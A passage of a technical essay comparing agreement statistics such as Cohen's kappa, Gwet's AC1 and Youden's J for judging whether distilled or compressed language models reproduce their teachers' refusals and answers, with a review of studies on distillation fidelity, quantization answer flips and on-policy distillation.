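Positive and negative agreement split raw agreement by answer:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

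negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Positive agreement ignores the prompts that both models answer, and negative agreement ignores those that both refuse. Neither corrects for chance. Positive agreement has the same formula as the machine-learning measure F1, and kappa comes close to it for rare behaviour. Its main advantage is that it is easier to interpret. B's score of 0.50 means that half of the two models' combined refusals were on prompts that the other model also refused. Swapping b and c doesn't change positive agreement, though, so C and D again get the same score.

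Youden's J, which the chemist William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, does treat one party as the reference. With the teacher in that role, sensitivity is the share of its refusals that the student keeps, and specificity is the share of its answers that the student keeps:

J = a/(a + b) + d/(c + d) − 1

J is 0 for a student that refuses at random or never refuses, and 1 for a perfect copy. It is the only measure in the table that separates C from D. C scores 0.99 because it keeps every refusal and 99% of the answers. D scores 0.50 because it loses half of the refusals.

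J also hides whether a student refuses too little or too much. It counts a percentage point of lost refusals as heavily as a percentage point of lost answers, although the first is a single prompt and the second is 99. J is 0.90 for a student that misses 10 of the teacher's 100 refusals and makes no other error, which is a safety problem. It is also 0.90 for a student that keeps all 100 refusals but refuses 990 harmless prompts as well, which would annoy its users.

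The Matthews correlation has the same numerator as J but treats the two models symmetrically:

Matthews correlation = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

It equals the square root of J with the teacher as reference times J with the student as reference, as long as both are positive. For Student C, the two J values are 0.99 and 0.50, which gives 0.70. The second is low because only half of C's refusals match the teacher's. For a student that never refuses, a + c is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and the measure is undefined in the case where a developer would most want a value.

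### Gwet's case for AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet argued for AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). He objected that kappa calculates chance agreement as if every verdict might be a guess, when competent raters know the answer to most items and guess only on hard ones. In his view, a correction for chance should therefore remove only the agreement reached by guessing.

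When at least one of two raters guesses by tossing a fair coin, they agree half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the probability that at least one of them guesses. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximates it by 4m(1 − m), which is 1 when the raters use both answers equally often and close to 0 when nearly all their verdicts are the same. The chance term of AC1 is half of this, or 2m(1 − m). For Student A and its teacher, the approximation implies that at least one of them guesses on about 2% of prompts.

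Gwet tested the idea by simulating raters who gave the right answer unless they were guessing. The common answer was correct for 95% of items. When both raters guessed on 5% of items, the true reliability in the simulation was 0.95. On average, AC1 came within 1% of the true value, while kappa was 32% to 39% too low. AC1 also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 in samples of 20 items, compared with about 0.39 for kappa.

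*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, reports the best-known test of the two measures on real data. Pairs of clinicians in Thailand interviewed the same patients four to six weeks apart and judged whether each patient had each of 12 personality disorders. Four pairs saw enough patients for analysis, between 8 and 19 each. Across the resulting 48 tables, one for each pair and disorder, kappa ranged from 0 to 1, while AC1 ranged only from 0.75 to 1.

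The researchers disliked how much kappa can change over a single patient. For both antisocial and histrionic disorder, the two clinicians gave the same diagnosis to one patient out of 19. They disagreed about two patients for antisocial disorder and one for histrionic disorder. With one fewer disagreement, kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.64, but AC1 rises only from 0.87 to 0.94. A clinician could reasonably prefer a coefficient that changes less.

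The study's most extreme cases support AC1 less well. In four tables, one clinician diagnosed one patient and the other diagnosed nobody, which is the same pattern as Student A's table with smaller numbers. Kappa is 0 in all four, and AC1 is 0.86 or 0.89. In ten other tables, neither clinician diagnosed anyone. Wongpakaran and colleagues list both coefficients as 1.000 for these, although kappa is undefined in such cases.

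### Objections to AC1

In Gwet's model, every verdict is either a correct judgement or a coin toss. Even the worst rater it allows, one who guesses every time, would refuse half of the harmful prompts. Student A refuses none of them, so it is giving the same wrong answer every time rather than guessing. A coefficient derived from this model cannot represent a rater that consistently misjudges one class, which is the failure a developer needs to rule out.

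AC1 has the same weakness in Gwet's own example. Two raters classify 125 people, and both say "yes" for 118 of them. One says "no" to five people and the other to two, but never to the same person. Raw agreement is 94.4%, and AC1 is 0.94. Pi is −0.03, which Gwet calls the opposite of what intuition would suggest. But an AC1 of 0.94 hides the fact that none of the raters' seven "no" verdicts matched.

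Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, give a more general objection. AC1's chance-agreement term, 2m(1 − m), is the probability that two raters disagree if they work independently and both refuse at rate m. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As one answer becomes more dominant, agreement by chance becomes more likely, so a given kappa requires higher observed agreement, whereas the same value of AC1 requires less.

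Independent raters can therefore have an AC1 close to 1. Suppose a student and its teacher each refuse 1% of prompts, and the student chooses its refusals at random. They would be expected to share only one refusal in 10,000 prompts, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.98. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme example, in which two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items. The raters must agree on at least 80% of items, because their "no" verdicts can't cover more than 20%. If they agree on exactly 80%, they disagree as much as possible, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

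Vach and Gerke also dismiss the claim that AC1 is less biased. Bias is the distance from a true value, and Gwet took the true value from the model he had used to derive AC1, so they find it unsurprising that AC1 came closest. His simulation shows that AC1 works when its assumptions hold, but doesn't test whether they do. AC1's small standard deviation is also less of an advantage than it seems, because a coefficient that hardly responds to the rare answer will vary little from sample to sample.

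They object most strongly to using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1, because Landis and Koch wrote them for kappa and AC1 is nearly always higher. They call the pressure to switch coefficients and keep the labels "an attempt of whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules". Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also consider the labels inappropriate for AC1.

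*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, still uses the Landis and Koch scale to interpret AC1. It had a second annotator repeat its quality checks and describes the AC1 values as "substantial to near-perfect". The lowest is 0.782, for surgical videos, where the annotators agreed on 83% of decisions. If they could only accept or reject, the chance terms of AC1 and pi add up to one, so pi can be calculated from these two figures. Chance agreement is then about 22% in AC1 and 78% in pi, which makes pi roughly 0.2. On the Landis and Koch scale, a kappa of that size is on the border between "slight" and "fair".

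### When AC1 and PABAK are defensible

Many researchers who study language models now prefer AC1. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses it as the main coefficient and includes Fleiss' kappa only for completeness. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compares AI and human judgments of whether documents answer a search query. In groups of queries where almost all labels are the same, kappa falls towards zero, while AC1 still varies from group to group. The paper treats this variation as meaningful, but it largely reflects variation in raw agreement, because AC1 stays close to raw agreement when disagreements are few.

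Whether the choice of coefficient is reasonable depends on the claim it has to support. For example, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested whether AI graders favour answers that merely look well sourced, and whether telling them to ignore citations makes them miss real differences in quality. Two people first checked the pairs of answers the graders would compare. The researchers reported raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 but not kappa, because their validation sets were skewed by design.

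One set contained 200 pairs whose members were supposed to be equally good. The two annotators agreed on 92.0% of the pairs, with a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918. Both called the pair equivalent in 183 cases and agreed on a different label only once. The published figures imply a kappa of about 0.1. This set gives almost no evidence that the annotators could spot a pair that was not equivalent. But Zhao and colleagues only needed to show that most of the pairs were equivalent, and 183 out of 200 supports that directly.

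Their main finding rests on a different set of 100 pairs, in which one answer was supposed to be moderately better. The annotators agreed on all 100, preferring the intended answer in 91, so kappa would have been 1. The researchers omitted kappa because it drops sharply on skewed data, but that did not happen in this set, and reporting it would have strengthened their case.

PABAK and AC1 are therefore defensible when the conclusion concerns the common answer, or when a separate figure covers the rare one. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 for agreement on which studies to include in a review, and separately reports "lost evidence", the relevant studies that a model wrongly excluded. This figure corresponds to the missed-refusal rate, and it would be 100% for a model that excluded every study.

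Neither coefficient can support a claim that raters recognise the rare answer. In the clinical-trial ratings of Zec and colleagues, AC1 was 0.88 where kappa was 0.04. AC1 was 0.78 where the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the rarer designs apart.

Menzner and Leidner suggest asking, before counting shared "no" verdicts as agreement, whether the raters considered the item and whether confirming an absence is worth as much as confirming a presence. When an aircraft engineer leaves a box unticked on a checklist of defects, the blank is informative because the engineer has checked for that defect. But a student model that answers a request for a soup recipe has shown nothing about how it handles harmful requests.

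The choice of coefficient matters even more when a grader checks each reply against several categories of harm and a developer combines the results into one figure. Menzner and Leidner show that the combined value is a weighted average over categories, with weights that depend on the chance term. If raters flag one category in 50% of replies and another in 1%, pooled kappa gives the common category about 25 times the weight of the rare one, while pooled AC1 gives the rare category about twice the weight of the common one. Because the AC1 of a rare category is high almost automatically, a long list of categories that hardly ever occur will raise the overall figure.

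Reporting several coefficients together is a partial safeguard. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports kappa, PABAK and AC1, although it wrongly describes AC1's chance term as independent of how often the raters use each answer. If the three coefficients are given to enough decimal places, readers can calculate PI² and BI² from them, and so recover nearly the whole two-by-two table. Readers still can't tell whether the student or the teacher gives the rare answer more often, since Students C and D differ in this but match on all three coefficients. Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers choose their main coefficient before they see the results, because otherwise they may pick the most favourable one.

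### How a balanced test set changes the scores

Adding harmful prompts to the test set raises Student C's kappa from 0.66 to 0.99 and changes most of the other scores too. The next table gives the results for 5,000 prompts that the teacher refuses and 5,000 that it answers, with each student making errors at the same rates as before. Student C, for example, refuses all the prompts that the teacher refuses and about 50 of those it answers.

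| Measure on the balanced set | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 50% | 74.7% | 99.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| PABAK | 0 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Scott's pi | −0.33 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Positive agreement | 0 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Negative agreement | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Matthews correlation | undefined | 0.57 | 0.99 |

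Every measure with a value for all three students now ranks them correctly. PABAK, which did not distinguish them on ordinary traffic, is 0 for A and 0.99 for C. Kappa, PABAK and J become identical when the teacher refuses exactly half of the prompts. Chance agreement for kappa is then 50% regardless of the student's refusal rate, which is what PABAK always assumes. Raw agreement is then the average of sensitivity and specificity, so doubling it and subtracting one gives J.

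J has the same value on both test sets because each of its two parts is calculated from only one kind of prompt. A developer can therefore estimate it from any mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, as long as each kind is representative, but this condition is easy to violate. Student B refuses half of the harmful prompts in ordinary traffic. If the developer fills the balanced set with 4,900 much more blatant requests, and B refuses 90% of those, its J rises from 0.49 to 0.89 although B has not changed.

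Balancing can also hide excessive caution. Only about 1% of Student C's refusals in the balanced set are to prompts that the teacher answers, but in ordinary traffic, where harmless prompts are much more common, 50% are. C's kappa of 0.99 fairly describes how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not how often a user who gets a refusal would have got an answer from the teacher.

### Choosing AI graders by Youden's J

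Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose J as the standard for choosing AI graders. They recommend reporting it as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2 and ranks graders identically. Their argument starts from what developers use graders for, which is often to compare how frequently different models misbehave. If a model breaks the rules in a share x of its replies, the grader will flag a share

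y = sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x)

The measured difference between two models' rates is J times the true difference. A grader with a J of 0.5 halves every true difference, and one with a J of 0 measures no difference. On this view, kappa is the wrong measure, because a developer who knows the correct labels wants to know whether the grader is right and doesn't need to correct for chance.

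In one example, 83 of 1,000 labelled replies break the rules. A strict grader flags 63 of the violations and 133 harmless replies, while a lenient one flags 47 violations and 69 harmless replies.

| Measure | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Positive agreement (F1) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.43 | 0.42 |
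| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The lenient grader, which misses 43% of the violations, scores higher on four of these measures, while the strict one, which misses 24%, scores higher on J. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. In 75.2% of cases, the grader with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked a group of models, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for F1.

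The advantage of a high J is smaller than this suggests, because false alarms add noise. If two models have true violation rates of 5% and 15%, and each grader scores 1,000 replies from each model, the strict grader measures an average gap of 6.1 percentage points and the lenient one a gap of 4.9. But the gaps are nearly the same relative to the random variation in each estimate, at 3.4 and 3.3 standard errors. If the true rates are 1% and 2%, the lenient grader separates the models slightly better. The simulation doesn't settle the question for good graders either, because it drew sensitivities and false-alarm rates at random from 0 to 100%, which made half of the graders worse than guessing.

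Collot and colleagues prefer one number because a pair of error rates can fail to show which of two graders is better. They acknowledge, however, that a safety team may care more about missed violations than false alarms, and they advise developers to also check the separate rates.

A more basic limit is that J is calculated as if the reference labels were correct. When the behaviour is rare, even a small error rate in the labels can distort J badly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and the labellers flag all 100 but also mistakenly flag 100 harmless ones, so that 1% of the replies are mislabelled. A grader that makes no mistakes then produces the same table as Student D and gets a J of 0.50, while a grader that repeats all the labellers' mistakes gets a perfect 1.

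If the labellers instead miss 30 of the harmful replies and make no other error, the perfect grader scores 0.997, while a grader that misses the same 30 scores 1. In distillation, the teacher's verdicts replace the labels, so Student D's J is 0.50 whether D has lost half of its teacher's caution or has corrected 100 needless refusals.

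## Telling fidelity to the teacher apart from shared accuracy

A student can match its teacher on most items without having learned anything from it. If a question has one right answer, two models that both get it right also agree. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independent models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The second and third must agree on at least 70% of items, because their errors cover at most 25% + 5% of them. The first and third can agree on at most 60%, because the third is right on at least 40% of items where the first is wrong. For two models with accuracies A and B, the limits are

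A + B − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |A − B|

The 75% model looks like a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model does if we judge by agreement, but neither is a copy. The minimum possible agreement also rises quickly as accuracy increases. Two models that each handle 99% of prompts correctly agree on at least 98%, whoever trained them.

### A second student from another teacher

Stanton and colleagues separate the two sources of agreement with a control:

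1. Train two teachers independently.
2. Distil one student from the first teacher.
3. Distil another student from the second teacher by exactly the same procedure.
4. Measure how often each student agrees with the first teacher.

The control student learned nothing from the first teacher, so its agreement with that teacher comes only from accuracy and the training procedure. Only the other student's additional agreement is evidence of fidelity to the first teacher. If that student agrees with the teacher on 85% of items and the control on 83%, the difference is two percentage points. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the control often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

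A student with a small lead may still have inherited faults from its teacher. If both teachers comply with harmful requests written as fiction, because their training data had the same gap, both students may learn to comply too. The control then cancels out this fault, even though each student got it from its teacher.

The 2021 experiments also showed that high fidelity can be hard to reach, though a student did reach it in one easy case. Stanton and colleagues trained a digit-reading teacher on only 200 images, which left it about 85% accurate. With the full training set, its accuracy would have exceeded 99%, and any other good digit reader would have agreed with it on almost every image. They then trained a student of the same design on the teacher's answers for 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test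 images. Two models that are each 85% accurate could agree on as few as 70% of images, so this student had copied the teacher's mistakes as well.

On CIFAR-100, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it less than 80% of the time, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to its training set. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, but its accuracy fell as more images brought its predictions closer to the teacher's. An exact copy would have had the same accuracy as the teacher, so the student could only do better by disagreeing with it. When the teacher was a stronger model that averaged the predictions of three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly as agreement increased.

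Lack of capacity can't explain the gap, since the student could have held the teacher's exact weights. Stanton and colleagues traced much of it to the training process. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Training reached the teacher's solution only when the student started close to it. Starting from a blend with 37.5% of the teacher's final weights brought agreement close to 100%, but starting from a blend with 25% did not.

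### A target with no teacher in it

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, asked how much distillation increases the similarity between student and teacher beyond what training produces anyway. They trained 4,189 models in 22 set-ups covering images, audio and text. The main experiments gave teacher and students the same architecture and initial weights, and included two controls. The first control learned from the correct labels alone, in a different order from the teacher. The second was distilled using a target that gave every answer the same probability, instead of the teacher's probabilities. This kept any benefit of softer targets but removed all information about the teacher.

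Most set-ups had three teachers, with ten students per teacher under each condition. The teacher's weight in the loss was 10%, 50% or 90%. A result counted as transfer only if the distilled students were significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were on most of the similarity measures.

The table shows average top-1 agreement with one teacher in each setting, using whichever weight gave the highest figure.

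| Setting | Labels only | Uniform target | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 84.7% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| Photographs, teacher trained on altered images | 80.4% | 80.5% | 86.4% |
| Spoken commands (SpeechCommands) | 85.6% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| Shakespeare, next character (Nano-GPT) | 75.4% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

On house numbers, students that had never received any output from the teacher still agreed with it 95.8% of the time, so agreement that high doesn't show that a student is a faithful copy. On spoken commands, distillation raised agreement by 3.0 points over training on labels, and the uniform target raised it by 1.9 points. The uniform target did this by increasing the students' accuracy from 87.0% to 89.2%, slightly above the accuracy of distilled students. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a student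 has learned from its teacher, although the teacher does sometimes contribute to it. The Shakespeare models and a smaller student on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, gained more accuracy from distillation than from uniform targets.

### Extra agreement on the teacher's errors

Mason-Williams and colleagues then split the extra agreement by whether the teacher was right. In the Shakespeare experiment, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 percentage points on characters the teacher predicted wrongly and by just over 2 on those it predicted correctly. Because the teacher was wrong about 43% of the time, nearly four fifths of the added agreement came from its errors. For the photograph teacher trained on altered images, agreement rose by about 12 points on its errors, far more than on its correct answers.

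The loss function suggests a reason. Let w be the teacher's weight, and let p and q be the probabilities that teacher and student give to a wrong answer. At temperature 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for that answer is

q − w·p

Training on labels alone would push q towards zero. Including the teacher moves that target to w·p. If the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and its weight is 0.9, the student is pushed towards 0.72, even though the label contradicts that answer. When the teacher is certain and right, its target is the same as the label and adds nothing. The two photograph teachers in the table also fit this explanation. The first matched 99.98% of its training labels, so its targets added almost nothing to them, while the second matched only 84%.

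Mason-Williams and colleagues call this pattern "negative asymmetric transfer", but it can occur even if distillation doesn't favour errors. Any good model already matches most of the teacher's correct answers, so agreement on those has little room to rise. Suppose a control matches 90% of the teacher's correct answers and 60% of its errors. A perfect copy of the teacher would gain 10 points on correct answers and 40 on errors, so it would also meet their definition. Whether or not distillation favours errors, when an accurate student agrees with its teacher more than the controls do, much of the extra agreement is likely to be on the teacher's mistakes.

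They confirmed this by training a teacher on text in which every "the" had been changed to "tha", then counting how the models completed the letters "th". The teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Students trained on labels alone wrote "tha" 106 times and "the" 665 times on average. Distilled students matched that "tha" count when the teacher's weight was 10%, but reached 199 at 50% and 436 at 90%, nearly as many as the teacher.

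Larger students copied more errors. As the researchers widened the Shakespeare student from a tenth of the teacher's width to the full width, the gain in agreement on correct answers grew 2.4-fold and the gain on errors grew more than fivefold. A higher temperature reduced both gains, but it reduced the gain on correct answers proportionally more. With a half-width student, going from temperature 1 to 4 cut the largest gain on errors from 6.3 points to 2.2, and the largest gain on correct answers from 1.85 to 0.11. All of the text experiments used small models that predict single characters, so these effect sizes may not carry over to chatbots.

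### When closer copying makes a student more accurate

Two other studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about fidelity and performance. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks, 14 of which allowed them to compare final answers. The rank correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was statistically significant on only two of those 14, both sets of arithmetic word problems. Both correlations were negative (−0.63 and −0.37).

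Similar reasoning did not predict performance either. Ramesh and colleagues compared the wording of the students' and teachers' worked solutions, and the correlation between similarity and performance was 0.01 on two of the arithmetic tasks. The teacher still affected performance, since one student's average result on the mathematical tasks dropped from 55.9% to 5.9% when they added heavy random noise to the teacher's scores before distillation.

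Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found a strong positive link between how much distillation raised a student's agreement with its teacher and how much it raised the student's accuracy. They varied how much data the student had relative to its teacher, and compared each distilled student with one trained on labels for the same images. The accuracy gain was largest when data was scarce. With about a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, a student trained on labels was 35.4% accurate, and distillation added 25.5 points. With the full set, the student trained on labels reached 74.4%, and distillation added 2.1 points. Label smoothing, which softens the labels without a teacher and is equivalent to the uniform target of Mason-Williams and colleagues, added about half a point in both cases.

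These results are compatible, because the effect of closer copying depends on which answers the student copies. If T is the teacher's accuracy, r the share of its correct answers that the student also gets right, and s the share of its errors that the student gets right, then

student accuracy = T·r + (1 − T)·s

Matching more of the teacher's correct answers raises both r and the student's accuracy. Matching more of the teacher's errors can't raise accuracy, and it lowers s whenever a copied error replaces a correct answer. The table gives an invented example in which the teacher gets 80 of 100 questions right.

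| | Right where teacher is right | Right where teacher is wrong | Same error as teacher | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, labels only | 50 | 5 | 5 | 55% | 55% |
| Weak student, distilled | 70 | 2 | 12 | 82% | 72% |
| Strong student, labels only | 76 | 6 | 8 | 84% | 82% |
| Strong student, distilled | 78 | 2 | 14 | 92% | 80% |

Distillation raises both students' agreement with the teacher, but it makes the weak one much more accurate and the strong one slightly less accurate. The students that Lanzillotta and colleagues trained on little data resemble the weak one, because they were much less accurate than their teacher and had many correct answers to gain. The strong one is more like the students in Stanton and colleagues' work that had the same architecture as their teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that training on labels works better than distillation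 once a student has enough data, because the fixed teacher's errors limit how far the student can improve.

The results for language models are harder to interpret. Ramesh and colleagues correlated results across students of different sizes, teachers and distillation methods, and the benefit of distillation falls steeply with size on most of the mathematical tasks. A correlation across such a mixture doesn't show what would happen to one student if it matched its teacher more closely. The positive result is also limited, because it comes from image classification, and in one of Lanzillotta and colleagues' own experiments a higher temperature improved accuracy while lowering agreement on the training data.

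### Answers that change while the score stays level

Compression raises the same problem in a simpler form. A developer stores a model's weights with fewer bits, or removes some weights, and wants the compressed model to behave like the original. The usual evidence that it does is a similar benchmark score.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models give the same answers. They tested six ways of storing a model's weights with fewer bits on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised it by 43% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

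Dutta and colleagues found that gains and losses nearly cancel because the model is less confident in its wrong answers, so a small disturbance overturns them more easily. This offsets the fact that a right answer can go wrong in several ways, while a wrong one can be corrected in only one. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the top option led the second by 0.76 in probability when the answer was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

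Suppose the original answered 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. At those rates, 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If about a third of those 53 change to the correct option, 18 become right. Accuracy drops by only 1.2 points, from 60.0% to 58.8%, although 83 answers are different.

Such changes may be harmless if an application resembles the benchmark and only the average score matters, but Dutta and colleagues argue that most applications don't meet those conditions. In open-ended conversations graded by GPT-4, compressed models with many flips did markedly worse than the originals. A matching score is even less reassuring in a safety test. Student B refuses exactly as often as its teacher, but it refuses only half of the prompts that the teacher refuses.

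### What KL divergence adds and what it averages away

KL divergence and similar measures can help to tell fidelity from shared accuracy. On spoken commands, the uniform target raised the students' accuracy and their agreement with the teacher, but moved their probabilities further from the teacher's. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. It was 0.085 for students trained on labels, 0.120 with the uniform target and 0.059 with distillation.

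A low divergence needs a control, just as high agreement does, because part of any divergence reflects only how confident the two models are. On ImageNet, students trained half on uniform targets had a lower divergence from the teacher than the best distilled students (0.099 against 0.106), although they agreed with its top answer less often (72.6% against 76.5%). This is probably because the teacher spreads its probability widely, so flattening a student's predictions brings them closer to the teacher's regardless of what the student has learned.

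Averaging causes a further problem. Felicio explains why texts with the same average KL can have different numbers of changed top tokens. (Felicio also calls these changes flips, but counts them whether or not either answer was right.) The number of changes depends on the square root of KL at each token, but reports average KL itself. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another a tenth of the tokens have 0.1 and the rest have zero. Both average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first text and 0.03 in the second, so the first should have about three times as many changed tokens. Mathematical solutions resemble the second text because the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and ordinary prose is closer to the first.

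Felicio recommends total variation instead, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Average total variation was close to the share of changed tokens. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the altered models had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. Across models and texts, total variation put 1.3% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 11% for KL. Within one model and text, KL put only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order, so it is still a sound way to rank compressed copies of the same original.

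None of these averages distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Felicio compared two versions of Gemma 3 4B, each with some weights removed by a different method. They had the same KL on a set of mathematical problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

Felicio did not test distilled students, so it is also unclear whether total variation would predict their changed answers as accurately. The near-equality depends on compression disturbing a model's scores much as random noise would, but distillation can shift them in a particular direction, as it did when students learned to write "tha".

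## Agreement measured on text the student wrote

Because a student in use continues from its own words, on-policy distillation trains it on text it has written itself. One round has four steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a complete response.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the response, and gives each token a probability based on what the student had written up to that point.
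3. The training program compares this probability with the one the student gave the same token.
4. The program makes the student more likely to write tokens that the teacher rated higher than the student did, and less likely to write those that the teacher rated lower.

The student then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. In a common version, the training signal for token yₜ is

aₜ = log p(yₜ) − log q(yₜ)

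where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If the student gave a token 0.60 and the teacher 0.06, the signal is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. If both gave it 0.95, the signal is zero. Averaged over the tokens the student might write, −aₜ equals the KL divergence with the two models swapped, known as reverse KL. Training therefore rewards agreement on the student's own text.

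A teacher can agree with nearly every token of a wrong response. Suppose a problem asks for 7 × 8 + 6, and the student writes "7 × 8 = 54". The teacher gives "54" a low probability. When the student then writes "54 + 6 = 60", the teacher gives "60" a high probability because it predicts each token from the preceding text, which now includes the error. The final answer is wrong, but the teacher gave only one token a low probability.

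Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a long stretch of such agreement a "low-KL agreement trap" in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*. More than 60% of the responses they sampled during training contained a long stretch of low KL. However, they didn't separate right responses from wrong ones, and KL is also low where the student is on a correct path and both models confidently predict the same next tokens.

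The better evidence comes from cutting responses off where such a stretch began. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 30.3% to 31.1%, and the training responses became 60% shorter. Cutting responses at random points achieved about two thirds of the gain for the smaller of the two students but lowered accuracy for the larger one.

### Agreement on failed responses

Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, did separate right from wrong. The student, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,024 responses to mathematics problems in eight batches, each with its own random seed. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, served as the teacher, and an automatic checker marked the final answers. Ma then scored every token by

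d = p/q − 1 − log(p/q)

and counted the token as low-divergence if d was at most 0.15. This means that the teacher's probability for the token was between about 0.55 and 1.65 times the student's. The two models may both have thought the token unlikely, so low divergence doesn't mean that the teacher would have written it.

The table gives the share of all tokens in each combination of divergence and outcome. The Qwen2.5 row is from a repeat of the experiment with an older pair of models, and the last row includes only problems that the Qwen3 teacher solved in all four attempts.

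| Setting | Low divergence, right answer | High divergence, right answer | Low divergence, wrong answer | High divergence, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all problems | 24.58% | 1.61% | 67.84% | 5.96% |
| Qwen2.5, all problems | 26.71% | 1.19% | 67.68% | 4.43% |
| Qwen3, problems the teacher solved 4/4 | 79.43% | 4.66% | 14.76% | 1.16% |

Ma calls the third column "agreement-on-failure". Most tokens have low divergence and most belong to wrong responses, so a large overlap is inevitable, and the column's 67.84% does not by itself show that agreement is concentrated in failed responses. Multiplying the two rates gives the overlap expected by chance, as it does for agreement between two raters, and this can be compared with the observed share. Ma does not report this comparison, so the following calculation is new and uses the published shares.

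| Setting | Low-divergence tokens | Tokens in wrong responses | Overlap expected if unrelated | Observed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all problems | 92.42% | 73.80% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5, all problems | 94.39% | 72.11% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3, problems the teacher solved 4/4 | 94.19% | 15.92% | 15.0% | 14.8% |

In all three settings, the overlap between low divergence and wrong responses is slightly smaller than independence predicts. For the main pair, 91.9% of the tokens in wrong responses have low divergence, against 93.9% in right ones. Using low divergence to predict that an answer is right would give a Cohen's kappa of 0.01 between prediction and outcome. Token agreement therefore carries almost no information about whether the answer is right. Ma makes the same point, noting that 26.6% of low-divergence tokens and 21.3% of high-divergence tokens belong to correct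 responses.

Under the same sampling settings, the teacher, Qwen3-32B, got 38.2% of its own attempts right, not much better than the 36.2% for the student, Qwen3-8B. A teacher that would often have made the same mistake can't be expected to disagree with it, so the problems that the teacher reliably solves are important. On the problems that the teacher solved four times out of four, the student's accuracy was 86.9%, and agreement-on-failure fell to 14.76%, but only because there were fewer failures. Within wrong responses, 92.7% of tokens still had low divergence, so a teacher that could solve the problem did not disagree more with the tokens of a failed attempt.

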